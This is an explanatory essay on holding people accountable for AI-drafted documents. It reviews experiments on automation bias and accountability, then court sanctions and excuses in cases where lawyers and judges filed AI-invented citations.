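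People often choose between process and outcome accountability according to whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 study of American managers, who tended to favour outcome accountability for people they suspected of misbehaving when nobody was watching. When they learned that teachers had manipulated test scores under outcome accountability, liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to switch to process accountability. Conservatives blamed the teachers and wanted stricter outcome accountability. The two sides swapped positions when corporate managers had manipulated figures on the promotion of minorities. A scandal over AI-drafted documents may therefore only reinforce what people already believe about officials.

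### Asking about both

Some banks and investment firms combine accountability for process and for outcomes. They limit the risks that employees may take with the firm's money, then reward them for the returns they make within those limits. Someone who breaks the limits can lose his job even if he makes a large profit. In the tournament, members of the hybrid group were individually about as accurate as those who answered only for outcomes, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

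Patil and colleagues warn that hybrids can also go wrong, because people with two goals may neglect one or take too long to decide. Public officials may be especially vulnerable to this. Accountable Governance, a website of researchers at Utrecht University, describes work by Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen on officials who answer to several legitimate authorities and often have to put one ahead of the rest. The three researchers ran an experiment with public-sector decision-makers, some of them in Britain, to find out whose demands come first.

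In a related experiment, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic scenarios that varied the number of audiences and how much their demands conflicted. Both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect. A single audience can also make conflicting demands. An official can be ready to explain both how she checked a report and what errors remained, because careful checking helps with both. Her position is harder if her superior wants her to open every source and publish by Friday.

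Suppose she signs an AI-drafted report with 40 references, two of which are fictitious. A week later, an auditor who has looked up all 40 asks her two questions:

- **Process:** "Which references did you open before you signed, how did you choose them, and what did you do if one did not support the text?"
- **Outcome:** "How many of the 40 references turned out to be fictitious?"

If she opened ten at random, she had a 56% chance of missing both fakes, so she may be able to defend how she checked but not how the report turned out. A colleague who signed a report without reading it, but happened to have a careful drafter, could defend only the result.

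## Does accountability reduce over-reliance on machine advice?

Accountability sometimes reduces over-reliance on machines, but the experiments conflict. In some, people who had to answer for their decisions caught more of an automated aid's mistakes, while in others they did no better than anyone else. Most experiments on accountability used simple aids in simulated flights or searches. The larger recent experiments with AI tested payment instead.

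### Following an aid that one knows to be fallible

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how often people follow a faulty aid in the ordinary course of a task. Eighty students worked on a simple flight simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

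The aid made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The participants guessed that about 82% of the aid's recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94%, so a high opinion of the aid doesn't explain what they did. They were also busy keeping a symbol on a moving target throughout. But checking took only a glance at another part of the screen, far less than it takes to look up a reference, and most of the time they either didn't look or believed the aid anyway. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes may therefore not be enough for an official with a pile of other documents to sign.

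### Students, pilots and the feeling of being accountable

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce automation bias among students doing a simulated flying task. According to Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, the bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Responsibility for narrower targets, such as response speed or the steering task, did not reduce it.

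That difference makes sense, because checking the gauges takes time, and someone who is held accountable for speed has a reason to accept the aid's recommendation at once. An official whose superior asks only whether the draft will be ready by Friday is in much the same position, and she may feel very accountable for the draft without checking any of it.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with cockpit computer screens in place of most traditional dials, using simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The accountability that the researchers imposed had no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

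The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation had checked it more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same pattern in one experiment with students and another with pilots. This pattern may seem to show that accountability works, provided that people feel accountable.

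But nobody assigned the pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. Suppose half of the pilots are conscientious. They check the automation 80% of the time, and 80% of them say they feel accountable. The other half check it 40% of the time, and 20% say they feel accountable. Pilots who say they feel accountable will then check 72% of the time and the rest 48%, even if the feeling has no effect on checking.

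The cause could also run the other way, since a pilot who has checked everything carefully may be more willing to say he felt accountable. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. If an organisation surveys its signatories and finds that those who feel accountable check more, it should be equally careful about concluding that it needs to make the others feel accountable.

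Accountability may still affect professionals despite the non-significant result. Airline pilots already answer to their employers and regulators, and they know how serious a mistake can be, so a researcher's instructions may add little accountability. Similarly, signing their reports may have added little for journal reviewers who already answered to an editor.

### Two small experiments with students and a game

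Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify what they saw on a screen in a simulated combat task. They received advice from an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

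Someone who always followed the aid would have been wrong 40% of the time with the 60% version and 20% of the time with the other. So if accountable students did equally well with both, they were presumably not just following it. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may improve performance. But a difference between two groups can also disappear because the better group gets worse, and four groups of about 13 students each are too small to support a firm conclusion.

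*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports an experiment in which forty people played a computer game with no researcher in the room. The players could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about the game afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting any data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to report the same experiment.

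The player's own score and the partner's score also differed between the groups, but their combined score did not differ reliably. People who expected an interview did not say they were better prepared to justify what they had done. One group expected questions while the other believed nobody was recording its choices, so any difference may come from being watched rather than from expecting to answer questions. A promised interview seems to have changed behaviour without a superior present, which is encouraging for signatories, but sharing resources with a machine is very different from catching its mistakes.

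### Telling people that they are responsible

Many organisations only add a line to their guidance saying that the user remains responsible for whatever the AI produces. Kupfer and colleagues tested something close to this in recruitment, where a person usually has to review the software's recommendations because European law restricts fully automated decisions.

Participants chose job applicants using a dashboard showing an AI system's analysis and recommendations. Some received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, and a third group learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers measured how intensively people checked the recommendations and how many suitable applicants they selected.

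The warning about errors led people to verify more, but telling them they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers. People who verified more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. This correlation doesn't show that verifying improved their choices, because careful people may do both. Those who had received the warning also rated their own decisions more highly, but this is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

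The difference may arise partly because the warning that the system makes errors gave people a reason to open an applicant's file. Being told that they were responsible for choosing applicants probably taught them nothing, because they already knew it.

The warning's success is harder to reconcile with the results for the NASA students, who also knew that their aid was fallible but followed it anyway, perhaps because they were steering at the same time. Experience may work better than a warning. Kupfer and colleagues describe several studies in which people who saw an aid fail during training then relied on it less. A ministry could imitate this by showing its officials an invented reference from one of their own drafts.

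### A bonus for accuracy, and the cost of objecting

A much larger experiment used a task closer to checking a document. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 Americans, recruited online, to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves so that they could control the mistakes.

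Each participant saw ten tables. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers scored only the last seven answers, and four of those seven statements gave a wrong figure. Participants judged roughly two-thirds of the seven correctly, compared with the half they would have got by guessing.

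Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, since someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence, or it may have looked out of reach. The researchers also suspect that people were already doing their best and that the task was hard for them.

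The kinds of error they caught support that suspicion. They caught 82% of AI errors such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of those in which the AI had copied a real figure from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count, even though these rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. In one table the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

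The researchers also varied how much work it took to object. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type objected less often and accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68% against 66% in a simple comparison, and there was no difference after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

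So the extra step made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the AI was wrong. The researchers counted missed errors and needless objections equally, so the two effects cancelled out in this experiment. They would not cancel out for a signatory, for whom an invented reference is usually far worse than a wasted search. A form that lets an official approve a draft with a tick but requires her to write a paragraph to query it is likely to make her miss more errors.

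People's attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, while people who liked automation accepted more wrong figures. The researchers had measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the participants took. These findings, like the one about pilots who felt accountable, are correlations, so making an enthusiastic official more sceptical might not make her more accurate.

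The AI's first three answers were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, yet both groups treated the remaining seven alike. This seems to contradict the training studies, but many participants who saw the wrong answers may never have noticed that the AI was unreliable. Unless someone told them the answers were wrong, they could find out only by catching the errors themselves.

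### Money and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A signatory who cannot tell whether a claim is right can send the draft back or mark the claim as unverified. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say they don't know when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, so following it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

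In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could ask it. The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
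|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | No | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Rule repeated at every question | No | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Rule repeated, advice always shown | No | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| | Shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Money did help people who had AI advice. They gave more correct answers and asked for the advice somewhat less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, in the experiment that let them ask and repeated the rule). But they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI, and got fewer right.

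Relying on the AI's advice also lost people money. Those who could ask for advice and saw the payment rule at every question answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong. They gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, which comes to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions. They could have avoided this loss by declining every question. People in the same experiment without AI would have lost about 3 cents.

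AI advice also made people more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without money at stake rated theirs at an average of 76 out of 100 with AI advice and 30 without it. A signatory's confidence in an AI draft may therefore be a poor guide to whether she could defend it, and a superior who asks only "Are you sure about this?" may get a sincere yes from someone who could not.

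These results are more encouraging about incentives than those in *Bias in the Loop*. The payment rule may be one reason. The film participants gained or lost money on every answer, while those checking emissions could win only by beating 90% of the others. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate but more confident. Incentives did not eliminate the problem in that study.

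Money is only a substitute for accountability here, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger stakes or a risk to reputation would have a larger effect. The researchers did not ask participants to explain their answers, record whether they looked anything up elsewhere, or test an AI that is usually right. The last omission matters because an official who has found the first 40 references in a draft sound has better reason to trust the next one than these participants had to trust their AI.

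### When having to explain makes the machine more attractive

Accountability could increase reliance on a machine if people think its advice will be easy to defend. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked participants to estimate the value of a house. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell the house, and others had to report it on a business loan application, where they could expect someone to examine it. After making a first estimate, participants saw another from either a human estate agent or an algorithm and could revise their own. The researchers then calculated each person's weight of advice.

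When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they relied more on the algorithm if they were reporting the value than if they were deciding whether to sell. The researchers think that people who expect scrutiny want to appear objective, and that an algorithm seems more objective than an estate agent. In a further experiment, people told to aim for objectivity preferred the algorithm more strongly than people told to aim for accuracy.

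Other participants saw a high but imperfect accuracy rate for their adviser. Seeing this rate increased reliance on the human adviser in both situations, but it increased reliance on the algorithm less when people were reporting the value. Someone who expects to justify a number may find it awkward to admit that it came from a program that is sometimes wrong.

This working paper doesn't show that anyone relied on the algorithm too much, since moving towards a good estimate is sensible. Selling a house also differs from applying for a loan in ways other than the need to justify a number. But the result fits the acceptability heuristic, except that participants adopt a source their audience will respect rather than an opinion the audience holds. An official might similarly keep a precise AI-generated figure because it looks more defensible than her own rough one, whether or not she could later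 blame the machine. A superior can make this less attractive by asking where the figure came from.

### Code review, and the experiment that is missing

Programmers have more experience than most professionals of reviewing machine-written text. In code review, a colleague normally reads a change to a program before it is added to the product. Alami and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, studied how software engineers respond to reviews from colleagues and from a large language model. When colleagues reviewed the code, accountability was partly shared, and engineers owed their team good code under a kind of social contract. Accountability became individual when the model did the review, and engineers answered mainly to their own professional standards.

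In that study, the machine reviewed work that people had to answer for, whereas a signatory reviews a machine's draft. The study is still relevant when an office replaces a second human reader with an AI checker. The AI may find errors that the colleague would have missed, but the official no longer has to answer to the colleague. Engineers with strong professional standards may not need that pressure. The study relied on engineers' self-reports and did not compare how many errors they let through, so it can't show how much losing that pressure matters.

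*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, raises the same concern about shared accountability. It also cites eye-tracking evidence that programmers look less at AI-generated code. This may reflect overconfidence, though people can also look less at text because it is easier to read.

A short search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that varied how accountable people were when checking long drafts written by a language model. The closest studies used single figures, film questions or a simulated cockpit. None of these tasks required people to decide where to look before checking anything, as the signatory of a 60-page draft must.

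### Why the results conflict

The table sets the main randomised comparisons side by side.

| Experiment | People and task | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Students in a simulated flying task | Answering for overall performance or accuracy | Fewer errors |
| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots in simulated flights | Accountability demands | No significant effect |
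| Shah and Bliss | 52 students identifying targets | Accountability | Less reliable aid no longer led to more errors |
| Kupfer and colleagues | People selecting job applicants | A statement that they were responsible | No more checking |
| Kupfer and colleagues | People selecting job applicants | A warning about system errors | More checking |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 people checking emissions figures | A bonus for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |
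| Marcoccia and colleagues | 2,508 people answering film questions | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Better answers with AI, but few refusals to answer |

Some of the conflict between these results may be due to chance. Suppose accountability reduces errors by half a standard deviation, a respectable effect. An experiment with two groups of 26 people would detect it only about 42% of the time, so two such experiments would get different results about half the time. Studies with favourable results may also be easier to find. When Wilkins looked for earlier work on accountability and automation, he found only two studies, both with favourable results, and did not count the one with the pilots.

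What people are accountable for probably matters as well. The best evidence comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, because their students did the same task and differed only in what they were accountable for. Being accountable for accuracy gave students a reason to look at the gauges that being accountable for speed did not. In the forecasting tournament, too, people accountable for accuracy did somewhat better than people accountable for following the approved method.

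People must also believe that someone will question them. Kupfer and colleagues told participants that they were responsible, but this does not necessarily make people expect questions. Even a real announcement can fail if people miss it, as the Dutch professionals apparently did with a notice about accountability. Similarly, money increased the number of refusals in the film experiments only when the researchers repeated the rule at every question. But they had also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminders may not fully explain the increase.

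Finally, people have to be able to check the advice. The students on the flight simulator had reliable gauges in front of them, so they needed only a reason to look. The people checking emissions figures could compare digits, but many could not apply the accounting rules, and a bonus could not change that. The film questions were harder still to check because the answer was not on the screen, so people could only rely on memory, search elsewhere or decline.

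The pilots do not fit this explanation well. They had the skill to check their instruments, yet accountability made no significant difference, perhaps because they already felt accountable to someone else. The explanation was also proposed after the results were known, and nobody has tested its parts together. To test them, a researcher could give officials a long AI draft containing two kinds of planted error, invented references and misapplied legal definitions. A random half would be told that someone will ask which sources they opened. If the explanation is right, that half should find more of the invented references than the others do, but hardly any more of the misapplied definitions unless they know the law.

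## Have court sanctions made lawyers and judges check AI-drafted filings?

Courts have fined, suspended and publicly reprimanded lawyers for filing AI-drafted text that nobody had checked. Some lawyers still do it, and a few have done it again after a judge caught them. It is much harder to tell whether the others now check more carefully, because invented cases that lawyers catch before filing don't appear in court records.

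Courts are still the clearest example of personal accountability for AI-drafted text. A named lawyer signs each filing, the opponent has a strong reason to look up its sources, and the judge can demand a public explanation. The officials who approved South Africa's AI policy faced less predictable scrutiny.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in an American federal civil case. When the rule took effect in 1938, the signature certified that the lawyer had read the paper and that, as far as he knew and believed, there was "good ground to support it". Massachusetts kept almost the same wording in its own version of the rule (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 1998). According to a bar-exam guide by Varsity Tutors, courts rarely enforced the original federal rule, partly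 because they had to find bad faith. Under the 1938 wording, a lawyer who read an AI-drafted brief and sincerely believed it could probably have signed it without opening any of the cases it cited.

In 1983 the committee that writes the rules admitted that Rule 11 "has not been effective in deterring abuses", as Goble quotes in *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*. *Federal Rule 11* reports that the committee also noted confusion about the standard lawyers had to meet and the penalties available. Since then, a lawyer's signature has certified a belief formed after reasonable inquiry, so good intentions are no longer enough if a reasonable lawyer would have looked further.

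The 1983 version also required judges to sanction every violation they found, and lawyers responded by filing large numbers of motions accusing one another of violations. By 1991 the committee's papers listed a complaint that the rule could discourage lawyers from abandoning a position after they found it had no support, presumably because doing so looked like admitting a violation.

Under the 1993 amendment, a lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper before an opponent can file a motion for sanctions. The 21 days do not apply when a judge starts the inquiry, as many have done over invented cases. The amendment also made sanctions optional and limited them to what will deter a repetition. Law firms now share responsibility except in exceptional circumstances, whereas the Supreme Court had held in 1989 that only the lawyer who signed was liable. A lawyer who keeps relying on a paper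 after learning that it is false now also violates the rule.

Citing a case that doesn't exist clearly violates Rule 11, but the consequences vary. In October 2026 a judge in Brooklyn held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, and that a lawyer who cited an invented case had broken the rule. She did not sanction him, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026). A more junior judge had already chosen to warn him instead.

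English courts rely on professional duties, orders to pay costs and, in serious cases, contempt of court. In a claim against the London borough of Haringey, lawyers cited five fictitious cases, which the solicitors later described as "minor citation errors" and "cosmetic errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the judge referred the lawyers to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs, but could not determine whether AI had produced the citations.

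Two senior judges then considered this case and another together in the High Court, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They decided against contempt proceedings. But they told law firm partners and the heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). In future cases the court would ask whether these leaders had done so. A partner who never saw the filing may therefore have to explain how the firm prepares such work.

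### Orders to certify how AI was used

Some judges also require a separate statement about AI. In April 2025, Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected a motion from a man representing himself because it cited false authorities. The court's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* then required him to disclose, for his later filings, whether he had used AI, which platform, and for which passages. He also had to confirm that a person had reviewed the AI text and that each authority supported the point he cited it for, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

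Other courts have less demanding requirements that apply more widely. A 2026 state court rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filings to include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

These statements are specific, which research on honesty oaths suggests may help a little. Lawyers can also argue about their wording. Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania had a standing order on AI when a lawyer filed a motion with at least one made-up case. A court had already sanctioned the lawyer for the same thing. He replied that the order did not clearly demand "human verification only", and that his opponents had left him no choice by refusing to discuss the dispute. By then he had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, according to Reason's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026).

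One determined offender doesn't prove that such orders fail. A researcher could measure their effect by checking every citation in random samples of filings from courts with and without the orders, before and after they began. Comparing the two kinds of court only after the orders began would mislead, because a judge may adopt an order because lawyers have been citing fake cases in her court.

### A rising count of cases

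The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI and, with some exceptions, leaves out allegations.

The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It listed about 1,800 in July 2026, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill AI (2026). The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

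The database's growth doesn't prove that sanctions have failed, because it could grow even while lawyers check a larger share of their AI drafts. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 briefs a year. In the first year they draft 10% of them with AI and leave a fifth of those unchecked. Every unchecked brief cites an invented case, and courts record 5% of these briefs, so the database gains 100 entries. In the second year lawyers draft 30% with AI but leave only a tenth of those unchecked, while courts, now more alert, record 10%. The database gains 300 entries, even though the proportion of AI drafts that go unchecked has halved. Judges would still be right to think the problem had grown, because the number of unchecked briefs would have risen from 2,000 to 3,000.

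A running total also cannot fall, but the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to research reported by Keckley (2026) in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*. Sanctions may have contributed, but AI tools may also have invented fewer precedents, or judges may have become less inclined to write about the invented ones. The database is crowd-sourced, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so some recent decisions may not have reached it yet. Decisions can also come many months after the filings they concern.

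Most of the people in the count are not lawyers. In the United States, 60% of the cases involved people representing themselves, according to a LawDistrict analysis described in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). In Britain, Lee counted at least 38 decisions in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, of which 21 involved people without a lawyer and only ten involved lawyers. Rule 11 applies to people who represent themselves, but they have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of earlier sanctions. If the American proportion still held in October, about 600 of the 1,492 US cases involved lawyers, while US courts receive millions of cases a year.

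The tools' error rates are better documented. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. At the lower rate, a lawyer who copied ten answers into a brief without checking would have about an 84% chance of including at least one hallucinated answer, if the errors were independent. How often such errors reach a judge also depends on how many lawyers check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Chatbots Behaving Badly, 2026) lists a study by Stanford researchers on detecting AI-assisted text in state courts. Detection would help to measure how many filings are at risk, but would not show whether anybody had checked them.

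A lawyer who only confirms that each cited case exists would miss nearly half of the errors LawDistrict reviewed. It found that 53% of the 3,609 errors were invented cases, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations.

### Lawyers who did it again

Some lawyers have filed invented material again after a clear warning. In a New York trademark dispute, a defence lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 in which 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. The judge asked him to explain, and his explanation contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he proposed a further brief with another invented case. He had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

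In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial because of the briefs, which the client had not written. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees.

A Louisiana lawyer had an even more direct warning. The Straits Times reports that after a law clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

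In another New York case, a lawyer let other people use his electronic filing account to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text", left over from an AI tool. After the court imposed sanctions and restricted further filings, the plaintiff filed a flurry of new motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026).

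These cases show that a warning does not always change the behaviour of the person who receives it, but they are little evidence of how often warnings work. If 95 of 100 sanctioned lawyers checked every citation afterwards, the courts would hear only about the other five.

### A fine for the head of the AI subcommittee

On 22 January 2026 Richard Rollo, a senior partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief in a dispute about paying legal fees in advance. Five days later his opponents told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented law. The judge, Lori Will (2026), describes what followed in a 1 July order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*.

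The next day Rollo acknowledged that he had used an AI tool, said a paralegal's review had missed the errors, and filed a corrected brief. He had removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the law. For example, the brief still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs usually have a financial stake in it. That decision concerned someone using company money for personal benefit and does not contain the idea.

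When his opponents pointed this out, Rollo complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. He insisted the cases were real and supported his arguments, and accused the other side of seeking a "litigation advantage". Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

She ordered Rollo and his firm to explain themselves in sworn statements. Rollo had to say who typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegals received, whether lawyers had verified the cited text, and whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. The firm had to describe its AI policies and how it had told Rollo about them. The questions about process were detailed, but they came more than five months after he signed.

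The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023, adopted a policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and trained more than 200 employees, according to The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). On 13 November Will fined Rollo $2,500, which he had to pay himself, and did not penalise the firm.

Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he presumably knew the policy and the risks better than most of his colleagues. He was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, which the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, delegated the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities. More training would probably not have taught him anything new, and Will thought it redundant. The firm's training may still have helped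 his colleagues, since nobody has counted the errors they caught after being trained.

Will called the duty to check "personal and nondelegable", but she accepted that senior lawyers routinely use juniors and paralegals to check citations, so the signatory does not seem to have to open every case. A lawyer who knowingly puts AI text into a draft must ensure that somebody has read the authorities and that they support what the draft says. Others can do the reading, but he is still responsible if it was not done properly.

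A Kansas patent case from February 2026 shows how checking can lapse when several lawyers share a filing. Five lawyers signed two briefs containing invented law, and none had verified the citations. One had written the text with ChatGPT and meant to check it. His partners never read the motion he prepared, an associate made a few changes but had not been told to check citations, and the local lawyer relied on the others. The judge imposed $12,000 in sanctions, including $5,000 on the lawyer who used ChatGPT, according to The National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*.

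Excusing a firm with a good policy gives other firms a reason to write one, but doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. In a decision published by the New York courts, a supervising lawyer said his level of review had given him no sign that a colleague's work relied improperly on AI, and that any such use violated the firm's handbook. Malatsi had similarly told MPs that there were no red flags.

### What two judges told the Senate

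Rule 11 does not cover judges' own rulings. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors, and both later acknowledged that staff had used AI. Julien Neals in New Jersey had ruled in a securities lawsuit, and Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on how schools teach about diversity. Wingate's order quoted text that was not in the state law and named people who were not parties to the case, according to The Washington Times (2025).

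Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. They replied through the federal courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, although the judge's chambers banned it. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order from information on the public record.

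Both judges blamed the errors on the release of an early draft that had skipped the usual reviews. Each said the draft "should have never been docketed", meaning entered in the court's official record. Both had signed the rulings, but neither said in his letter whether he had read the text first. If either did, he missed the errors.

Neals called the experience "unforeseeable", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier verbal ban on staff using generative AI. He has since put the ban in writing. In August, Wingate described the errors as "clerical". In October he said he had meant a failure to confirm the accuracy of certain information, rather than an error in legal reasoning. That definition would cover almost any invented quotation.

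His new procedure is more useful than his definition. A second law clerk must review every draft independently, and staff must attach a printout of every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database. Staff can't print a case from Westlaw if it isn't there. The printouts also make it much easier for the judge to check whether each case supports the ruling, though they don't prove that it does.

Lawyers' challenges led both judges to withdraw their rulings, but the judges gave full explanations only after Senator Grassley asked for them. Grassley praised both judges for their honesty. In February 2026 the federal judiciary issued ethical guidance on AI. A later opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware cites the guidance's section on accountability and verification.

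### "It was only a draft"

Lawyers, like the judges, have said that their faulty filings were drafts. In Massachusetts a federal judge found errors in about half of the citations in one lawyer's brief. The lawyer first said that he had rushed to file an "earlier draft" before a holiday. He later blamed typing mistakes, and after that he said he had been ill with flu. The judge took him off the case and made his firm cover what the opponents had spent on lawyers. In Ohio a lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases called her filing an "internal research draft", then invented quotations from five more cases in her written reply. Goble reports that the state's supreme court suspended her indefinitely, both for this and for neglecting clients. In November 2026 the Justice Department's ethics office referred two government lawyers for possible discipline. One had knowingly misled a court by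 blaming fabricated quotations on a mistakenly filed draft. The other had uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform.

People do sometimes file the wrong version. But a lawyer who gives this excuse presents a failure to check as a filing mistake, and implies that a later, verified version existed or soon would have. A judge could test the excuse by asking the lawyer for that version and the date he last saved it.

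The excuses resemble defensive bolstering, because these lawyers had taken a position in public before anyone challenged them. Rollo's correction fits especially well, because he had his opponents' list of errors and changed the punctuation but kept the argument. Haste could also explain his correction. Lawyers defend positions for a living and may have a licence to protect, so their excuses may not reflect what they privately believe. A lawyer who admits everything at once also gives the judge less to write about, so excuses are probably less common than published decisions suggest.

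Judges take these reactions into account. In setting the fine, Will weighed Rollo's early attempts to deflect blame against his later acceptance of full responsibility. In the New York trademark case, a bad brief led to a lost lawsuit partly because of how the lawyer behaved after the first warning. Lawyers therefore have a good reason to confess quickly, but perhaps slightly less reason to check before filing, since they can expect a prompt confession to keep the penalty small.

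## What if the signatory cannot check the draft, or prefers not to know?

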